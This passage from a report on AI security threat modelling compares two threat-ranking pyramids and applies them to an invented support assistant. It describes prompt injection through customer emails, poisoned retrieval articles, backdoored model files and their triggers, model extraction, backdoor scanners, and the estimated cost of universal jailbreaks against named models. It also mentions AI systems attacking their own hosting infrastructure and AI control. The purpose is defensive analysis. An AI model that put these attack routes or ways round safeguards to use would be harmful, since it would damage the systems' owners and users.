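The lowest and middle layers are also hard to tell apart. Output manipulation subtly changes inputs so that a model gets them wrong, and evasion slightly changes inputs so that a security model misses them. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy would put both under evasion. The two differ in what the model is used for. A photograph that fools a shop's image search does less harm than a file that fools a malware detector, and the detector's makers face opponents who keep trying. That may justify a higher grade for attacks on the detector, but the grade would then depend on the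 system under attack rather than the type of attack.

The follow-up post matches each layer to a lesson that Microsoft's AI red team drew from attacking 100 generative AI products, but few of the matches are convincing. Schneier (2025), in *On Generative AI Security*, quotes the lessons. The post matches model theft to the fourth, that automation can help testers cover more of the risk landscape, but this is advice about testing and has no special connection with model theft. It matches data poisoning to the sixth, that harms to people are common but hard to measure. It matches output manipulation, at the base, to the second, "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system", which means that an attacker can succeed without calculating which changes to an input would be most effective. The post paraphrases this lesson as a finding that simple attacks often get past safeguards. If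 they do, defenders have not found output manipulation easy to stop, and its low grade is hard to justify.

### Where the two orders disagree

The table gives the position of each threat, counting from the base of each pyramid.

| Threat or failure | AI Security Pyramid of Pain (6 layers) | Security Pyramid of pAIn (5 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| Poisoning | 1 and 5 | 2 |
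| Supply-chain attacks | 5, partly 1 | 5 |
| Model theft | No layer of its own | 4 |
| Model inversion | No layer of its own | 3 |
| Drift | 2 | Absent |
| Attack tools | 3 | Absent |
| TTPs in general | 6 | Absent |

The two rankings differ most on adversarial inputs. Ward and colleagues place them in the fourth of six layers from the bottom and associate them with sophisticated attacks, while *The Security Pyramid of pAIn* puts most of them at the bottom as the easiest to address. The higher position is reasonable for an adversarial patch that has to work on a real street. Both positions are probably wrong for prompt injection, even by each ranking's own criterion. An attacker can write an injection in a minute, which is too little effort for the fourth layer. Training a model on known injections leaves it open to new wordings, so injection is too hard to fix to belong at the bottom of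 a scale of defenders' pain.

Poisoning appears at two levels of the first pyramid because Ward and colleagues group threats by defence, with hashes and validation under integrity and supplier checks under provenance. The other pyramid gives poisoning a single grade of moderate, on the grounds that a team can validate its data and, if necessary, clean the data and retrain. The difficulty of recovery varies far more than one grade can show. A team can delete a false page from a retrieval store as soon as someone finds it, but if the false examples are in a large model's training data, the team may have to search millions of records and pay for another training run.

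The two pyramids seem to agree about supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model or a software component before it reaches its user, but they rank these attacks high for different reasons. Ward and colleagues' pyramid places an attack high when defending against it makes the attacker's work difficult, so the ranking assumes that the defender checks where models come from. The other pyramid bases the ranking on how much work it takes to secure a whole development pipeline and how far the damage can spread. A supply-chain attack on a company that downloads models without checks could be both severe and quite easy.

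Ratings from the research organisation RAND support this point. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which helps users identify and prioritise risks to their own systems, scores each type of attack separately for difficulty and consequence. TRANSCEND Media Service's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) reproduces the scale, on which a low-difficulty attack needs minimal skill and readily available tools, and a high-difficulty one needs advanced skill, deep access to the model and a way round strong defences. RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates this type of attack, which includes tampering through the supply chain, as moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. It notes that the growth of open model repositories and weak controls on provenance have made such attacks easier. This also supports Ward and colleagues' decision to make provenance a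 layer, since better records would presumably make the attacks harder again.

Model theft and inversion have no layers of their own in Ward and colleagues' pyramid. They could go under tools, which include programs that make a model reveal sensitive data, or under TTPs. The rival pyramid puts theft above inversion. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates theft low to moderate in difficulty and high in consequence, and describes it as relatively easy when the owner has no access controls or query limits. RAND's *Input Extraction* rates inversion moderate to high on both scales. RAND therefore rates theft as easier and more damaging, which fits the rival order only if that order is based on damage or on difficulty for the defender. The comparison is loose because RAND's page covers recovering what users type or upload, while the blog post is concerned with training data.

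Of these three attacks, RAND considers inversion the most difficult, yet it has the least serious consequences. The scores are expert judgments, and three attacks are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show how a single scale for effort and impact can mislead. A team that used difficulty as a guide to damage would rank inversion first, while a team looking for easy attacks with serious results would start with extraction.

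The remaining disagreements come from scope. The rival pyramid omits drift because drift has no attacker, and it omits attack tools because its layers describe what an attacker achieves, regardless of the program used. It has no separate layer for TTPs because every layer is already a technique or family of techniques, such as poisoning, evasion, extraction or supply-chain compromise, that an adversary can use with many different tools. The whole rival pyramid would therefore fit inside the TTP layer at the top of the AI Security Pyramid of Pain, which offers no way to rank the techniques within that layer.

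### The pyramid as a teaching and planning aid

Most of these objections concern the order of the AI Security Pyramid of Pain, which is considerably better as a list of things to look after than as a ranking. Security staff often already know Bianco's version, and this one introduces them to model performance and data provenance, which they might otherwise leave to data scientists. Both groups have a reason to watch a model's accuracy, since either drift or poisoning can lower it.

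The layers also back one another up, in any order. Suppose an attacker wants to replace a company's model with a backdoored version. A supplier check may catch the replacement at download. If the attacker swaps the file later, the hash will no longer match. If both checks fail, the benchmark tests will probably miss the backdoor, but the input filter may still catch the odd inputs that trigger it. The attacker has to get past each defence on the chosen route, and a team that has gone through all six layers is less likely to have left a route unguarded.

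Some of the pyramid's order can still be defended as a guide to how defenders should allocate their own resources. Ward and colleagues say that the defences at the bottom are easier to implement with automated tests and software, and that those at the top need more resources and skilled people. A team of two can hash its model file and set an accuracy alarm within days, but it can't run a threat intelligence unit. It therefore makes sense to start at the base, because the work there is easier and the later defences depend on it. Exceptions include a written incident response plan, which belongs to the top layer but takes very little effort, and tracing the origin of training data collected from the open web, which may be impossible on any budget.

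A law firm that rents a model to search its contracts could use the pyramid to plan its defenses in an afternoon. It has no model file to protect, so for integrity it would hash its system prompt and settings and restrict who can edit the contract store. For performance, it might ask the model the same 200 questions every week and compare the answers. It could run a free attack tool against a test copy of the system, screen incoming documents for hidden instructions, and record who uploaded each contract. For the top layer, it would name someone to follow new attacks and write down whom to call when something goes wrong. The firm could do all this without believing that provenance is harder for an attacker to beat than an input filter. But if it can afford only two of these measures, the pyramid is not a reliable guide to which two it should choose.

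Harguess and Ward use the model in roughly this way. They present it as support for allocating resources, and in their example, a team focuses more on vulnerable data pipelines while also preparing for highly complex threats, which amounts to putting resources at both ends of the pyramid. Their layer-by-layer summary runs from data integrity through adversarial inputs and tools to TTPs but omits data provenance. To choose between kinds of security assessment, they use a different pyramid, which orders tests by depth and realism. They do not use the six layers to decide which threats to test first.

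## Sorting one system's threats into classes

Before a team can rank threats, it has to describe them in enough detail to rate them. "Prompt injection" is too broad, because an injection that makes a reply rude needs a different rating from one that makes the system pay out money. The example used here is an invented company that sells kitchen appliances online, and its figures are also illustrative. The company's support assistant reads customer emails, retrieves help articles, sorts tickets into queues for the human staff and issues refunds.

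### From a boundary to a list of threats

The team starts by drawing the system boundary, which it can do by following one email. A small model, the ticket classifier, assigns the email to a queue such as billing or delivery. Software searches the retrieval store for relevant help articles and passes them, the email and the system prompt to a language model. The language model writes a reply and can call a refund tool, which sends an order to the company's payment provider. The boundary includes everything on this path that the company can change or configure, so the refund tool's permissions are inside it and the payment provider's computers are outside.

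Next, the team lists the components and their suppliers. The company trained the classifier on its own old tickets, downloaded the language model as a file from a third party, and gets its help articles from support staff and appliance makers. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an OASIS project, recommends a training data manifest that records each source's exact version, origin, hash, contents and processing. Most of these fields also work for models and help articles, and adding a field for who can edit each component helps with the next step. The list should also include components built in-house. The coalition calls it a dangerous misconception that these are secure by default, because an insider with access to storage can alter a model and leave few traces.

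The team then lists the attackers it will consider and what each can already access. For this system, the attackers are anyone with an email address, people who can submit help articles, competitors, and someone who has broken into the model's supplier. If the team leaves an attacker out, it should write down why, so that later readers know the omission was deliberate.

Finally, the team writes each threat as an actor, a route and a consequence.

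| Threat | Actor | Route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone with an email address | An email containing a refund instruction | The assistant pays a refund nobody approved |
| B | Someone who can submit help articles | A false article planted in the retrieval store | Customers receive false answers |
| C | Someone with access to the supplier's files | A tampered third-party model file | The assistant obeys a hidden trigger, or the file runs malicious code |
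| D | A competitor or fraudster | Many test emails, with a record of how the classifier sorts them | The attacker has a copy of the ticket classifier |
| E | None | Questions about a newly launched product, unlike the old tickets | Drift sends tickets to the wrong queue |

Writing out the route often reveals a condition that the threat depends on. In D, the attacker has to learn which queue each email went to. This is easy if the automatic reply names the queue ("we have passed your message to Billing"); otherwise the attacker has to guess from who answers. Different routes to the same consequence also need separate entries. A refund instruction could arrive inside a help article, but planting an article takes different access from sending an email, so the team would list it separately from A.

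### Three ways to assign classes

A team can sort threats by the parts of the system they target. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) defines eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation or monitoring criteria, validation or monitoring results, and hyperparameters (the settings that control a model's design and training). For each asset, the team asks whether an attacker could read it, write to it, or withhold it altogether. Reading and writing each have four degrees. One degree of writing, "contribute", means adding material without being able to read the rest. For example, someone who emails the system can contribute to the model's input but cannot see the system prompt and help articles that it also contains.

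The team then compares these powers with the minimum that each known attack requires. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, a backdoor attack requires contributing to the training data and making limited changes to the inputs. Any customer of the appliance company can already send inputs. If the company retrains its classifier on recent emails to correct the drift in E, any customer can also contribute training data. The repair for E would therefore make a backdoor in the classifier possible, which the list of five threats does not show.

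The team records an assumption about each outside component and a reason for it, such as "nobody altered this file after release, because the supplier's signature is valid". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also accept the supplier's reputation and a model's wide use as reasons. Wide use is weak evidence against a backdoor, since thousands of people can use a model without typing the trigger.

Starting from assets suits a system with many bought-in parts, or one whose owners expect to check it against new attacks every month, because they can reuse the asset analysis each time. It takes more work at the start. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues support the approach with worked cases, including a retrieval system and a coding agent, but don't measure whether teams that use it find more threats.

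A quicker way is to go through a fixed checklist. STRIDE, an established checklist for ordinary software, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives each category an AI counterpart: model impersonation, data or model poisoning, loss of provenance, model inversion, resource exhaustion and alignment bypass (getting a model past its safety rules). The team maps how data flow through the system, marks the points where trust changes, and asks about all six categories at each point. It then draws attack trees, diagrams of the steps leading to an attacker's goal, and chooses defences by risk score. At the point where emails enter the support assistant, considering resource exhaustion would lead the team to ask what happens if an attacker sends 50,000 very long emails, which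 none of the five threats covers.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot much like the support assistant, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customer emails. The analysis identified the emails as a critical entry point and injection through them as a likely attack. The testers then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% after the testers stripped markup from retrieved documents and separated the email text from the instructions. The result supports those two defences more than the checklist, because untrusted emails were the obvious place to look and no comparison team worked without the categories. The trial also used only one small model in a sandbox. The checklist still suits a small team's first session, especially if its members know STRIDE from other software.

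Either method can give each threat a single class, which loses information when an attack enters in one place and does its harm in another. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of agents and sorts the threats into 32 families. It labels each family by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it, with several labels allowed in each dimension. Threat A would get "reasoning and planning" for the part affected, the line between the agent and its environment for the boundary crossed, and both goal integrity and authorisation for the properties violated.

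Labels like these are useful for agents with tools and memory, and for lists too long to read through. Someone could use them to find every threat that enters by email and ends in an unauthorised action, but not to rank those threats. The labels also don't record the order of events or their causes, so the team still needs the sentence that gives the actor, route and consequence. The architecture labels show which types of agent researchers have tested, so a missing label doesn't mean that a type is safe.

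Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect defenders to do best by combining methods that start from assets with methods that start from attacks. For the support assistant, it would be sensible to spend an afternoon on the STRIDE-AI categories and then do an asset analysis of the model file and the retrieval store, the two components that outsiders supply or write to. The assistant's five threats are too few to need a system of labels.

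### Placing the five threats in the pyramid

The table applies two of these methods and the six layers of the AI Security Pyramid of Pain to the same list.

| Threat | Layer of the pyramid | Asset and attacker's power over it | STRIDE-AI category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund instruction in an email | 4, adversarial input detection | Inputs: contribute | Alignment bypass |
| B. False help article | 1, data integrity, and 5, data provenance | Dataset: contribute | Data or model poisoning |
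| C. Tampered model file | 1, data integrity, and 5, data provenance | Model parameters: make arbitrary changes | Data or model poisoning |
| D. Classifier extraction | None; nearest is 3, adversarial tools | Model parameters: inspect indirectly | None; nearest is model inversion |
| E. Drift after a launch | 2, AI system performance | None | None |

B and C each fit two layers because the pyramid splits poisoning between integrity and provenance. A team that needs one layer for each threat can ask whether the tampering happened before or after it recorded a hash. If someone edits an article or swaps a model file afterward, an integrity check can catch the change. A new article, or a file that was already bad when the company downloaded it, has no earlier hash to compare against, so only a record of its origin can help. By this test, B and C as written belong mainly under provenance. The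 team should still record both layers, because a slightly different route would move the same threat to the other layer.

D fits none of the layers well, because Ward and colleagues give model theft no layer of its own. The adversarial tools layer is closest, but someone could copy the classifier with an ordinary script that sends emails. STRIDE-AI has a similar gap, since it mentions model stealing as a danger to the model but describes information disclosure as recovering training data. Baek and colleagues include extraction only if the attack depends on something specific to agents. The simplest solution is to add a class called "model confidentiality". Putting D in the tools layer would lead the team to look for attack programs when it should be counting queries.

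The pyramid handles E better than the methods built around attackers do, because it has a layer for drift and they don't. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue that also covers drift but lists it under performance and poisoning under security.

### Telling an attack from a fault

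*FactSheets* (2018), an early proposal for standard declarations about AI services, pointed out that poisoning can look like drift. Suppose the appliance company launches a smart oven, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 88% within a week. The team can start with the easiest check, which is the files, then move on to the data and the pattern of the fall.

For the files, it compares the hash of the running classifier with the hash it recorded at approval. A mismatch means the file has changed, whether through an attack, an interrupted copy, a failing disk or an unlogged update. Copying the approved version again and reading the access log will usually identify the cause. A digital signature adds evidence about who released the file. The supplier creates it with a secret key, so an attacker who replaces both the file and the hash published beside it cannot produce a valid signature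 without that key. The Coalition for Secure AI advises verifying signatures after training, before deployment and while the system runs.

The team can also compare files with lists of known malicious ones. Krawczyk and colleagues print the hashes of four malicious model files from the public library Hugging Face. Exact matching is easy to evade, so they suggest fuzzy hashing, which scores how similar two files are, but its use on AI models is still at an early stage. For C, the team should also run a malware scanner. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), ordinary scanners address malicious code that is hidden in a model file and runs when a computer loads it, but they can't detect a backdoor in the model's parameters, because it contains no code.

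Next, the team can validate the data in the retrieval store by checking that each article has a known author, agrees with the other articles on the same subject, and has a second person's approval if it mentions payments or phone numbers. These checks can find a wrong refund period, but they can't show whether an employee mistyped the number or an attacker chose it. The edit log can help the team tell which happened. A single error by someone who edits articles every day suggests an accident, while six articles changed at night from one new account, all in a way that benefits the same person, suggest an attack.

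Drift statistics compare recent inputs with a baseline from a period when the system worked well. A simple one adds up the sizes of the changes in each topic's share of emails and halves the total.

| Topic | Share before launch | Share after launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Delivery | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Returns | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| Smart oven | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

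The changes add up to 40 points, so the statistic is 20%. This means a fifth of the mail has moved to a different topic. The team then splits accuracy by topic. If the classifier still gets 95% right on the old topics but only 60% on emails about the oven, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, which accounts for the whole fall. This is strong evidence of drift. A fall confined to billing emails, whose content hadn't changed, would be much more suspicious.

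The Coalition for Secure AI recommends setting such baselines in advance, with automatic thresholds and scheduled retraining. It counts outdated reference material as drift too, so E can also make the assistant's replies worse if nobody has written help articles about the oven.

These statistics have limits. If the company moves refund requests from the billing team to the returns team, the correct queue changes but the emails don't, so accuracy falls while the statistic stays at zero. Splitting accuracy by topic also requires people to check a sample by hand. With 200 checked tickets a week, chance alone typically moves a 95% score by about 1.5 points, so a 7-point fall is easier to distinguish from chance than a 1-point fall. An attacker who knows the launch date can also time an attack for the same week, when everyone expects accuracy to fall.

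Sometimes a problem is both a fault and an opening for an attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans. These are shortcuts that a model learns from its data without anyone planting them. If most old tickets containing the word "solicitor" were urgent complaints, the classifier may send any email with that word to the urgent queue. A customer who notices this can use the word to jump the queue. The team should list the shortcut under performance and its exploitation under adversarial inputs.

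### What a false alarm rate does to rare attacks

Suppose a larger company runs 20 models for 50 weeks, or 1,000 model-weeks, and attackers tamper with a model in 2 of them. A performance alarm goes off in half of the model-weeks with an attack and in 5% of those without one. These figures are illustrative too.

True alarms: 2 × 0.5 = 1

False alarms: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9, or about 50

Only one of the 51 alarms, about 2%, comes from an attack, and the other attack sets off no alarm. Making the alarm more sensitive would help little, because catching both attacks at the same false alarm rate would give 2 true alarms among 52. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would leave 1 true alarm among about 6, few enough for a team to investigate properly.

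At the original rates, the support assistant's two models would produce about five false alarms a year and one true alarm a decade. The staff would soon treat every alarm as drift, and they would nearly always be right, so the hash comparison should run automatically after each alarm. It takes seconds and doesn't depend on the staff still believing an attack is possible.

### Backdoors that the average hides

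Performance monitoring is weakest against the backdoor in C. Suppose the trigger appears once in 100,000 requests and always produces a wrong answer. The backdoor then adds at most one error, so an accuracy of 95% falls to no less than 94.999%. Over 100,000 requests, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. That is roughly 70 times the effect of the backdoor, even though the one triggered request could be for a large refund.

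In experiments, backdoors barely change a model's overall scores. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent send private data out through its tools. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, while the models lost less than 1% on a general conversation benchmark. Two-word triggers also went off by accident on 0.2% to 0.3% of ordinary queries. At 0.2%, 100,000 ordinary queries would set off the backdoor about 200 times, and each time the agent might make a tool call that nobody could explain. Tool-call logs may therefore be a better place to look for a backdoor than accuracy figures, unless the attacker has chosen a rarer trigger.

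Researchers have also built scanners that check a model before anyone uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works because models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training and behave distinctively when the trigger is present. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts. Users don't need to know the trigger beforehand, but the scanner needs access to the model file, so it doesn't work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026). The appliance company has the file, so it could use the scanner.

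*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The detection rate is high, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in twenty, and it would raise about 200 false alarms in a library of 1,000 mostly clean models. The tested models also had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have.

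The scanner relies on memorised text, so it may not work for vaguer triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling step, on one model, but it gives an attacker who reads the paper a reason to choose a theme rather than a fixed phrase.

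Other scanners look for traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters, and the way a model was trained can cause false alarms. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the original method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms and kept every detection in that run. A company that downloads models rarely knows the training settings, so it could easily get such false alarms without recognising the cause. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that marked clean models "suspicious" in a first trial on eight models, and cautions that reducing false alarms may also make the scanner miss unknown backdoors.

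Reese and colleagues found that analysing a model's parameters for backdoors works best on small models with clean ones for comparison, and much less well on large models. Working backwards from a model's behaviour to find the backdoor's trigger did better in their programme's competitions but needs far more computing, and they regard detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. They had more success with probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity while it runs. The best probes ranked a triggered input above a clean one 99.8% of the time on average when the backdoor's response came straight after the trigger, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere later. The researchers had trained the probes on examples of the trigger, which a company inspecting a downloaded file doesn't have.

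If a scanner flags the support assistant's model, the company should replace the file rather than try to repair it, because Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. A clean scan also leaves some doubt. *AI Integrity* (2026), a guide to defending models against backdoors and hidden loyalties, lists "AI control" alongside secure infrastructure and audits of data and models because complete certainty may never be possible. For the support assistant, control could mean a refund limit in the payment software, which the model has no permission to change.

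## Estimating attacker effort

Ward and colleagues ordered their six layers without estimating how much effort an attacker would need for any of them. A team that ranks its own threats has to make those estimates. Effort is hard to estimate because it includes time, skill and access, which don't always rise together. One attack may take ten minutes but require an expert, while another takes no skill once the attacker has a stolen login.

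### Adding up the factors

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, handles this by giving points to five factors. These are the main values in its evaluation manual:

| Factor | Least effort | In between | Most effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | A week: 1; two weeks: 2; one month: 4; two months: 7; three months: 10 | Over six months: 19 |
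| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke kinds: 9 |

The evaluator adds the points. A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with basic ability could succeed. The higher bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). An attack that takes a month for a proficient person with public knowledge, moderate access and standard equipment scores 4 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 11, which is enhanced-basic.

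Adding the points makes sense only if they reflect how much of one factor makes up for another, and the manual's values are judgments. Three months of work (10 points) count for more than a group of experts from several fields (8 points), which a reader could reasonably dispute. Scoring the factors separately does let two people who disagree about a threat see which factor they disagree about.

The team also has to decide whether it is estimating the effort of a first attack or a repeat. Smart card evaluators score the two separately because finding a weakness may take an expert months, while using it afterwards may take an afternoon with a published tool. Similarly, wording that gets past a language model's safety filter can take skill to find, but anyone can copy it. Most companies won't be the first target, so the effort of a repeat usually matters more to them.

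### Grading the attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is about the theft of model weights (the parameters in a model file). It grades attackers instead of attacks, dividing them into five classes by the resources each class could put into one operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
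| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

A team can grade a threat by the lowest class of attacker that would probably succeed. This method suits a laboratory deciding whether it could keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights. It is less useful to the appliance company in the example, because one person with a few weeks could carry out threats A, B and D, and nearly everything on the company's list would fall into the bottom two classes. The classes are also unevenly spaced, since the budget rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then tenfold, then a hundredfold.

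*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the RAND report, draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. It ranks specifications for top-tier security tests calibrated to particular adversaries second among cost-effective priorities. A laboratory could use such tests to check whether it can withstand a given class of attacker instead of assuming that it can. Several of the paper's authors work at Irregular, which sells this kind of testing. They disclose the conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for its influence.

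Threat models in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it come fifth in the same ranking. RAND's five classes describe people with budgets, but an AI system already running on the servers starts with access that an outsider would have to pay for, so its budget is a poor guide to what it could do.

### Scoring the help that AI gives

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) scores only the effort an attacker needs to use AI in exploiting a known software flaw. It divides an attack into finding victims, preparing the malicious content, delivering it and setting it off. For each step, the analyst answers up to three questions in order and stops at the first yes.

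1. Are there ready-made AI tools or models for this step? If so, the step scores 0.
2. Are there datasets for training one? If so, it scores 1.
3. Can the attacker generate training data automatically? If so, it scores 2. If not, it scores 3.

The lowest score among the steps becomes the score for the whole attack.

Their first worked case is a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into the login page of a service-desk program. The first step, finding websites that run the program, scores 2 because they knew of no AI tool or dataset for it, but a web crawler could collect the data. The next two steps, writing and sending the request, score 0 because language models can already help with both. The command then runs without further work, so they skip the last step and score it ∞ to keep it out of the minimum. The overall score is min(2, 0, 0, ∞) = 0, the least effort.

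The other case is a flaw in a network switch that lets one command from a logged-in user stop traffic until the switch recovers. Finding out who owns such a switch takes physical access or inside contacts, so this step scores 3. Mehra and colleagues skip the remaining steps, and the result is min(3, ∞, ∞, ∞) = 3. They say that a team ranking flaws by this score alone could ignore this one.

That would be a mistake for anyone who wanted to know how hard the attack is. The switch gets a 3 because AI has almost nothing to do, and typing one command is easy for an insider. The minimum is also a poor summary of a chain of steps, because the attacker has to complete every step and the hardest one sets a floor on the total effort. It suited the AdFind detection rule, where the attacker could choose to defeat the easier of two checks. Mehra and colleagues want a worst case, and they reason that AI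 help with any step makes the whole flaw more exposed. This holds if AI speeds up the step that was holding attackers back.

They expect many ties because there are only four possible scores, and they leave empirical validation to future work. Ties have probably become more common since they wrote. General-purpose agents can now search the web, write code and attack networks, so the answer to the first question is yes for at least one step of most attacks. For the support assistant, an AI model could write the email in A, the false article in B and the test emails in D, and could look for a way into the supplier's network in C, so all four threats would score 0.

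### The measured cost of poisoning and extraction

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which made large models look harder to poison.

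The difference from the old assumption is large. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens.

Poisoned share: 250 × 1,680 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

Documents needed at a share of 0.1%: 0.001 × 260 billion / 1,680 ≈ 155,000

An attacker who had planned for 0.1%, a figure from earlier research, would have prepared about 600 times as many documents as necessary.

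The experiment assumes that the attacker can already put 250 documents of any wording into the training data. The attack it tested also caused only a nuisance and stole nothing. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But that attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, and they note that its feasibility is less well studied. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The result removes one reason to think that big models are safe from poisoning, but the largest model they trained from scratch is small by current standards, so the result does not show how much effort it would take to attack a big one.

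An earlier paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023), calculated that someone with no access to the developer could have altered 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million captioned images for $60. This figure can't be combined with the previous result to get a price per document, because that result was for text and this one is for images. Carlini and colleagues also warned the datasets' maintainers, so the 2023 price is best treated as historical.

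The same goes for the best-known price for model extraction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), another team led by Carlini spent under $20 to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, with only a paying customer's access. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. One layer is a small part of a model, and the attacker in threat D wants a classifier that sorts emails the same way and doesn't need the original's parameters.

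### The measured cost of defeating safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models by trying to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for each model, one that works across many harmful requests, and tried it on requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the older model and over 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

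Part of the gap arises because the expert broke the older model with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. The 7 hours include the time spent inventing a new jailbreak. Anyone who obtained that jailbreak could presumably use it much faster, until the developer blocked it. The institute also expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack.

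Attacker effort depends heavily on the attacker's goal and choice of model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, put the time needed to jailbreak a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models aren't necessarily safer. The institute found almost no relation between a model's score on a science benchmark and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance).

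In July 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models, using one automated toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI estimated that breaking Grok 4.5 would cost $58 for every domain, or $24 for the cyber domain alone, and that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

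These prices assume an unskilled attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less. The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of one kind of search and isn't evidence that a jailbreak exists at that price.

There is less evidence on attacker effort for prompt injection, and the nearest figures are success rates. In the STRIDE-AI trial, 15% of attacks still succeeded against the defended chatbot. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 1/0.15, or about seven, emails per success, which would still take only a morning.

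### The measured cost of breaking into a network

On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

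| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
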